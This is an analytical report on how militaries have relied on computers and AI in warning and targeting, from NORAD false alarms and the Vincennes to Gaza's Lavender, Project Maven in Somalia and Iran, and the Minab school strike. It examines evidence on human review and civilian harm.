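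A staff can make a similar check on its own questions in a few minutes by asking each one several times, replacing the countries' names with letters, and removing phrases such as "threatens the nation's survival". If the recommendation changes, someone should find out whether the names or phrases carried real information. Both "an armoured spearhead" and "twenty vehicles, fourteen labelled armoured, purpose unclear" could describe the same drone pictures of the column near the border. If one language model writes "an armoured spearhead" and another recommends a response, the wording may influence the advice before any officer has seen the description or the advice.

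## Investigations of false alarms and misidentifications before modern AI

Computers misled military staffs long before modern AI, and some of the official investigations drew on recordings, witnesses and examination of the computers. These investigations are useful because the people involved believed that a mistake could kill them, which no exercise or laboratory study can reproduce. The main cases differ in whether the computer's output was correct and whether people followed it.

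| Case | Was the machine right? | Did people follow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile warnings, 1979 and 1980 | No | Only as far as taking precautions | No attack; in 1980, bomber crews started their engines |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | No | No | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Mostly | No, they believed mistaken reports from colleagues | 290 people on an airliner died |
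| Patriot missile batteries, 2003 | No, in two cases | Yes | Three British and American aircrew died |

### Missiles that only some screens showed

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live system, which displayed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

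The alarms of June 1980 came instead from a faulty chip. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a US Senate investigation, explain that NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending a message formatted like a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, saw warnings of two missiles and then many more. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown, the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen showed none, because its data came by another route.

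Hart and Goldwater report that staff doubted the attack because the command posts had different numbers, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the sensors showed no missiles. The sensor readings were the strongest evidence because satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine while radars detect the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to produce the same false attack in both. The readings worked as an independent check because officers could see them as well as NORAD's processed summary.

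As a precaution during the checks, Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines within two minutes but stayed on the ground. The alert ended about half an hour later. Technicians then added a program to catch the error, but it missed the error on 6 June, when the 2s reappeared and the crews started their engines again.

The staff had a lot of experience dismissing alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted the formal conferences that officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess warning data.

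| Type of conference | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Routine, for harmless events or changes to sensors | 3,703 |
| To assess a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

There were nearly seven routine conferences a day and no attacks, so it made sense to doubt each alarm at first. But Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Real missiles also set off some alarms. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet launches that March in which one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers waited five minutes and learned that the missiles had come down in the Soviet Union.

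Brown concluded that human judgement had corrected the machines. The same reasoning supports current commitments to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, but his account may be too reassuring. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified records, reports that in 1979 NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes in Brown's account. Brown also told Carter that no US nuclear forces had increased their alert in 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings.

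During one of the alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was reportedly a minute away from telephoning the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better with an alarm that began at 2:26 a.m. The Archive also summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's objection that officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape for problems in the design of the whole system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the congressional auditor GAO, supports this view by attributing the system's shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

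Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer during a false alarm on 26 September 1983, had less evidence to work with. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, probably because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later said that he distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was right, but the second reason would also have led him to dismiss a small real attack. Much of the story comes from his own recollections, and the Soviet government did not publish an investigation comparable to the Senate's.

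### Patriot crews in Iraq

In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The crew requested identification electronically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. In another incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

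In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) said the causes of the attack on the Tornado included a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and the battery software's wide criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. The battery was also working alone. FlightGlobal reports that parts of its communications system were still on their way to the region and that its operators were newly trained.

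The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence against the software's label, so the Patriot shootdowns are a less clear example of automation bias than is often assumed. The Army's training is easier to criticize. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never included this finding, so crews could not have known when to be suspicious. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

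Coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a small error rate was dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,500 flights, although many flights probably never came near a battery. Even so, Hawley calculates that they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. The other nine engagements were against real missiles, and the Board judged eight of them clear successes and the ninth a probable one. In those nine cases, the system identified the threat correctly and following it protected people. The Army already trusted Patriot before the 2003 war, and Hawley links that trust to the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

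The Board found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more human control. More control would help only if operators had the time, the training and a second source of information, as the missile-warning staffs did.

### What Aegis showed on the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down.

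Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts that account. Aegis could not identify aircraft types. It tracked the airliner's position, speed, altitude and identification code, and an operator entered the first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's statements.

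| | What crew members reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An Iranian F-14 fighter | Nothing, because it could not tell |
| Identification code | A military code linked with F-14s | Only a code of the kind that airliners use, though military aircraft can send it too |
| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

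The military code probably came from the ship's own equipment. An operator had used a separate indicator to request the airliner's code as it took off. The indicator did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The indicator's poor design gave the crew a reason to doubt the main system, which was correct.

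The altitude error was harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he depended on people reading it from smaller consoles. One operator, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, called out that it was descending while his console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air warfare adviser passed on the reports without checking his own console. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Training the crew to question computers would not have corrected their over-reliance on each other.

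Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

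A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, also tracked the airliner. Two of the frigate's crew thought the aircraft was a regular civilian flight, and the captain judged that it was no threat. A crew could therefore interpret the data correctly, although the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

The *Vincennes* crew's expectations also came from experience. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft and ships by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, so a crew that started from the airport's timetable would have thought an airliner much more likely. Officers had the timetable, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

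Without the tapes, the crew's account might have been accepted. Several crew members remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time the ship fired, but it was at about 13,000. Fogarty concluded that one of them was recalling the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

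### When a feared attack guides the search

In 1981 the Soviet Union began an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to find early signs of a Western first strike. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a related KGB computer model that used some 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet and American power. The model set American power at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior at 40, and in 1984 the Soviet score was about 45. The weights reflected a theory that a stronger United States would be tempted to strike first, which the model's calculations could not test.

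Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers collecting for RYaN reported alarming signs they did not believe, because headquarters in Moscow had asked for them. He described instructions to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for a rise in the price paid for donated blood. Headquarters apparently did not know that British donors were unpaid.

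Suppose 10% of checks on such signs look suspicious in an ordinary week. An agency that makes 100 checks will receive about ten alarming reports. If those reports frighten officials into making 1,000 checks, the agency will receive about 100, even though nothing in London has changed. Headquarters therefore needs to know how many checks found nothing and how often the same signs appear in peacetime. Historians still disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

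Israel made the opposite error before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army's investigations, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion but considered it unrealistic. The night before the attack, they noticed unusual signs, including Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards. Similar activations had earlier come to nothing, which created the danger Brown had described in 1980.

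Reliance on technology made the failure worse. The defence of the border depended on early warning from intelligence and on a barrier with sensors, cameras and remotely operated guns. Hamas used drones to disable some of the cameras and guns at the start of the attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, acknowledged in its summary that it had trusted the barrier too much. Neither summary blames an AI program for missing or wrongly ranking a warning. People explained away relevant signs that the sensors and intercepts had supplied.

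### From faulty chips to learned models

Independent sources, training and expectations would matter just as much with a machine-learning system, but tracing an error would be different. Engineers could find the chip that produced the 2s, and an air force could read Patriot's criteria and ask for narrower ones, but a trained recognition model has no single rule to read or tighten. Faults in older systems were not always easy to trace either. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure of 1979 and that the suspect chip of 1980 did not fail again in tests. A learned model has an advantage here because engineers can run a saved copy on thousands of recorded cases and measure how often it makes a particular mistake.

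AI errors may be harder to spot in the moment. The false attack of 1980 looked absurd because missiles appeared to have landed without destroying anything. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs. If a language model summarised a faulty missile count, it might turn contradictory data into a coherent account of an attack and send the same account to every command post. Officers would then lose two of the three clues they had in 1980. They would keep the third, the sensor readings, only if they could still see those readings separately.

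These cases also come from a biased sample, because governments usually investigate disasters and frightening near misses, not cases where a crew ignores a wrong label and nothing happens. Unlike the experiments on cadets and students, most of these investigations therefore cannot show how often people rely too much on machines. Even at NORAD, where an error could have contributed to a nuclear war, Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of false data from computer and communications faults before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that such faults produced false data two or three times a year.

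## Reports from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Investigators of the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns could examine recordings and software and question the people involved. Outsiders who study AI in more recent wars mostly rely on official statements, interviews with unnamed soldiers, and counts of strikes and deaths. These sources give a fair idea of which systems armed forces used and how many targets they attacked, but seldom show whether a particular warning or target was correct.

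### Ukraine's shared maps

Ukraine's defence ministry and NATO partners created Delta, a platform for managing battles and planning operations. It gives commanders live information and maps, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. If a scout and a drone crew both report tanks near a village, for example, a commander can compare the reports on one map. The government formally adopted Delta in February 2023. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers events up to September 2024, could not establish how often Ukrainian forces used it or with what results.

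Other Ukrainian programs do narrower jobs. Griselda gathers intelligence from satellites, drones, social media and hacked Russian databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote in 2023 that information reached its users 28 seconds after entering the system. That figure doesn't measure whether the information was accurate. Kropyva, which volunteers began building in 2014, runs on an Android tablet. A scout enters a target's coordinates, and the program sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps calculate the shot. Between 90 and 95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it.

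It is unclear how much of Ukraine's gain in speed comes from AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not determine whether Kropyva or GIS Arta, a similar program that assigns targets to artillery units, uses machine learning. Some experts call such programs "traditional software". Much of the gain may therefore come from tablets and good network connections.

Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, has said that his company's software is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". The claim is hard to test because several programs may handle the same target. For example, Palantir's software might find a Russian gun in satellite images, Delta might show it to a commander, and Kropyva might calculate the shot.

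The United States also used Maven to find targets for Ukraine. Kraus says that by May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps was often sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that America was fighting Russia. Each included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The number that were real targets is not public. Kraus calls this period arguably Maven's breakthrough, while Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, describes Maven's results in Ukraine as mixed. Both descriptions may be fair, since American staff were retraining the algorithms during the war.

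Much less information is available about Russia. The state company Rostec says its Acacia-E command system can track 2,000 aircraft at once, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found no clear evidence that the army uses it.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israeli officers described the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 as "the first AI war". A system called Alchemist warned troops of possible attacks, Depth of Wisdom mapped tunnels, and Gospel recommended targets for the air force. The army had set up a division in 2019 to produce targets faster. In December 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said the division was identifying as many targets in a month as the army had once identified in a year.

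After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, by its own count. An Israeli colonel said that the army could now assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. Once that happens, finding more targets no longer allows more attacks, so the staff could in principle spend the spare time checking targets.

Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Another system, Where's Daddy, tracks whether people on the target list have entered their homes. Most public information about the three comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose journalists interviewed Israeli insiders.

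According to these journalists, Lavender analysed surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage, it had marked 37,000 people. For the first two weeks of the war, intelligence staff checked samples of the resulting list. After a sample proved 90% accurate, they stopped checking and treated the list as an order. Staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, to check that the person was male. One source quoted by Airwars said they had "zero added-value as a human".

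The journalists' sources gave a similar account of Gospel. They said staff went through its suggestions with a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In June 2024 it said that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. It also says that operational and legal teams examine Gospel's suggestions. Both sides agree that intelligence staff used the software, but they disagree about how carefully people checked its output. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. Some analysts think the army designed Lavender as a store of intelligence and then used it to validate targets, which would help to explain why the descriptions differ so much.

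If the 90% figure was right and applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, or only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. The true number could be higher or lower, because the 90% figure came from a sample. If the sample had 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2,500 to 5,000 mistakes.

At twenty seconds per name, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or three working days for ten people. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher whose phone records resembled a militant's.

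### The thresholds commanders chose

Someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score from 1 to 100 marks a person as a target. Suppose Lavender was right about 96% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores and 88% of the next 27,000. The whole list would be about 90% accurate and would wrongly include some 3,600 people. A commander who stopped at the first 10,000 names would wrongly include only 400, but would also leave out nearly 24,000 militants.

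Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths they will accept in a strike. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli order, issued within hours of the Hamas attack, allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

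This reporting places much of the responsibility on the limits that commanders set rather than on the software's accuracy. Even if Lavender had marked only real militants, attacking them in their homes would have killed relatives and neighbours. But the software also affected the number of civilian deaths, which depends on both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The order allowed more deaths per strike, while the software supplied more people to attack and, through Where's Daddy, alerted officers when they were at home.

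### Maven's arrival in Somalia

Project Maven started with a demonstration, for which a startup received $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on drone video wherever a chosen object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work liked the demonstration, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in real use by the end of the year. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven arrived that December at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

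In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. It draws on Airwars' records of alleged American strikes since 2007. The figures in the table come from The Intercept's article, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

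| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, despite claims by advocates of military AI that it would. The figures support that conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence that Maven increased the harm, and the article acknowledges other causes.

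Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The main question is therefore why the number of strikes rose. Maven may have contributed to that increase, because its purpose was to help find more targets.

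Chance alone could explain the increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. The share then rose by about seven percentage points, but with so few strikes the 95% margin of error is about 11 points in either direction.

The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Before that, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so they also applied during part of the "before" period. Monthly strike figures would help separate the effect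 of the rules from that of Maven. If strikes had already jumped in the spring of 2017, the rules would be the more likely explanation.

The "after" period in the comparison begins with Maven's delivery, but the troops in Somalia disconnected the system at first, so it had no influence on strikes for part of that period. Airwars does not know when Maven began to affect decisions, or how often it did.

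### Counting the dead, and knowing which strikes used AI

The US military counts far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than Airwars does. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of airstrikes and raids. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while the military has confirmed five. The estimate is based on incidents that the military has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the local reporting as fair.

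The study's minimum of 104 deaths in just four years is higher than the 91 at the bottom of that range, so it probably includes reports that Airwars considers weaker. Including them matters mainly if the quality of reporting changed. If local journalists paid more attention as the bombing increased, recorded deaths would rise even if the real death rate did not. A separate count by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism lists 63 US air and drone strikes and between 0 and 29 civilian deaths for 2019, which shows how uncertain such figures are.

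A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months and places that did not. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and in at least one case it may not know. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had been standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. A military spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that Moore had described.

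Supporters of Maven argue that it could save civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone video sooner. An algorithm might have spotted people the crew overlooked. But this is a guess about one strike, and like the claim that Maven caused deaths in Somalia, it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

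Studying the current campaign in Somalia will be even harder. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that Africa Command had acknowledged by early December 2026, and notes that the command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025.

### The bombing of Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. By then, Maven had grown from a program that labelled drone video into the US military's main decision support platform. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who described how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture. It then identified the friendly unit best placed to attack a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack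 and the weapons. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

Officials have published several totals for the number of targets.

| Period | Targets struck in total | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 320 |

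The first two totals come from press accounts of officials' statements, including *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The third comes from the White House. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, gives 13,000 as the total after one month, but the official period is 38 days.

After the first day, the pace fell by about two-thirds and then stayed level. This suggests that staffs had prepared much of the first day's list before the war, so the most quoted figure may be a poor measure of how fast Maven finds new targets. The later pace was also somewhat below the roughly 430 targets a day that Israel claimed in Gaza in 2023, though the two militaries may count targets differently. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, nevertheless predicted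 that people would remember Iran as the first large operation "really driven" by AI. Sankar has a commercial interest in that claim, and Israeli officers had said much the same about Gaza five years earlier.

Klare reports that many analysts fear such speed leaves too little time for human review. The published totals are not enough to tell whether they are right. If one person had spent an hour checking each of the 13,000 targets, the checks would have taken about 340 hours of work a day, or 43 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large command could probably have managed. But the checks may have been much shorter, and officers also had to consider targets that they rejected. Central Command has not released the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the share of targets they rejected, all of which outsiders would need to judge how careful the review was.

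The White House says every target was legitimate. Journalists have documented the destruction of civilian buildings, most notoriously a girls' school in Minab, but no public source shows which targets AI suggested and which people found without it.

### What Claude did inside Maven

Accounts conflict on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The military began integrating Claude into Maven in late 2024, according to passages from The Washington Post reproduced on the blog skybrian-links. The passages describe a system that proposes targets, tracks logistics and summarises incoming intelligence. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central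 to Maven.

Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of the larger Maven system and disputes the popular picture of a chatbot at the centre of American war planning. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that, a week into the war, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, and that the reports relied on two unnamed sources. When Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, praised the military's AI in March, he referred only to "a variety of advanced AI tools".

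All the accounts describe Claude as working inside Maven, and none suggests that it ordered attacks. They differ on how much of the targeting to attribute to it, partly because "target identification" can mean either finding an object, such as a radar in a satellite image, or choosing from objects already in the system. Maven's image-recognition models were built to do the first. Klare describes the combined software as producing lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranking them by strategic importance, and drawing up new lists after reading damage reports. Language models are well suited to sorting and ranking from text, so Claude could have had a large influence on which targets officers saw first without having found any of them.

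The best-supported conclusion is that Claude helped staff summarise intelligence and work with target lists. It is not known whether its rankings changed which sites US forces attacked, or how often it was wrong. Software can do harm by ranking an outdated entry on a target list highly, even if it invents nothing. Hours before the opening strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, but Central Command still used it in the strikes.

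### Faster targeting and the course of the war

American officials said Maven let their forces strike Iran's military so quickly that it could not rebuild. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, also reported that Maven and Claude together were "reducing Iran's ability to counterstrike" and turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

Nine months after the first strikes, O'Connor found little sign of a decisive victory. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively blockaded. The opening strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son had replaced him. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, armed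 forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and the systems do not help determine whether hitting more targets will win the war.

This criticism applies more to how leaders used Maven than to the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI had largely worked as programmed. The outcome cannot show that faster targeting failed, because nobody knows how the war would have gone with slower strikes, and Iran might have hit back harder. But the war does undermine the use of target counts as a measure of progress. Ranking missile batteries by military value leaves out how Iran's leaders will respond to losing them, just as the scores in planning simulations leave out aims that nobody has turned into points.

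In September, Stanley, who called Maven "magic on the battlefield", admitted that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He said the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but much worse at connecting its supply chains to support a fight lasting several months.

### Maven's spread through the US military

Use of Maven has kept growing despite doubts about what the Iran campaign achieved. It had reached more than 60 sites by 2018, but many potential users were reluctant. Google, an early partner, let its contract end in 2019 after employee protests. Palantir's prototype display became the Maven Smart System, which had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026, and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, linked the last doubling to the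 Iran campaign.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon had already raised the limit on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion. Until October, only certain Marine Corps units had access to Maven, and only on one secret network. Every command in the corps, including the reserves, can now get accounts on any network its members may use. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training meeting in August, and that the corps now files its routine situation reports through it.

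The number of users does not indicate how well Maven works, because some may only file reports or track supplies, and others may keep using it because their command requires it. The rapid growth also means that many new users have to judge Maven's output after only a few months with it, whereas the XVIII Airborne Corps spent years learning its faults in exercises with the developers nearby.

Staff may have fewer other systems to compare Maven with. Stanley told Defense One that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves staff from copying data between screens, but they are also less likely to see two screens disagree, as happened during the false missile alarm of June 1980.

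## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and US records still listed it as a military site. The missiles seem to have hit the building that American officers selected, so the error was in what those officers believed the building was.

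*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials who said the bombing of Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and a provincial governor who said the school was hit an hour later. A strike that early almost certainly came from a target list that staff had prepared before the war. The base next door was a real military target, and Just Security notes that the Guard's navy was still using buildings on the same block as the school, so the American records were wrong about the school but not about the neighbouring buildings.

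The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first suggested that Iran could be to blame. But The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk missile. Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

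In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council also held the United States responsible. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News. This supports the idea that the building was misidentified, though it doesn't show what the officers who chose it knew about it.

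The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. The Associated Press quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes a finding that the United States made a civilian object the object of an attack. The finding of indiscriminate attacks may refer partly to a separate strike on Lamerd that day, for which US Central Command denies responsibility. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it.

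Nobody has published a final count of the dead. The UN mission puts it at 157, including 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 in March, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities who put the number at 175 or more. The Associated Press reports Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, whereas Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as 168 children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. One of the two outlets may have confused the number of children with the number of dead.

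### How a school stayed on the target list

The school had been recognisable from above for years. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

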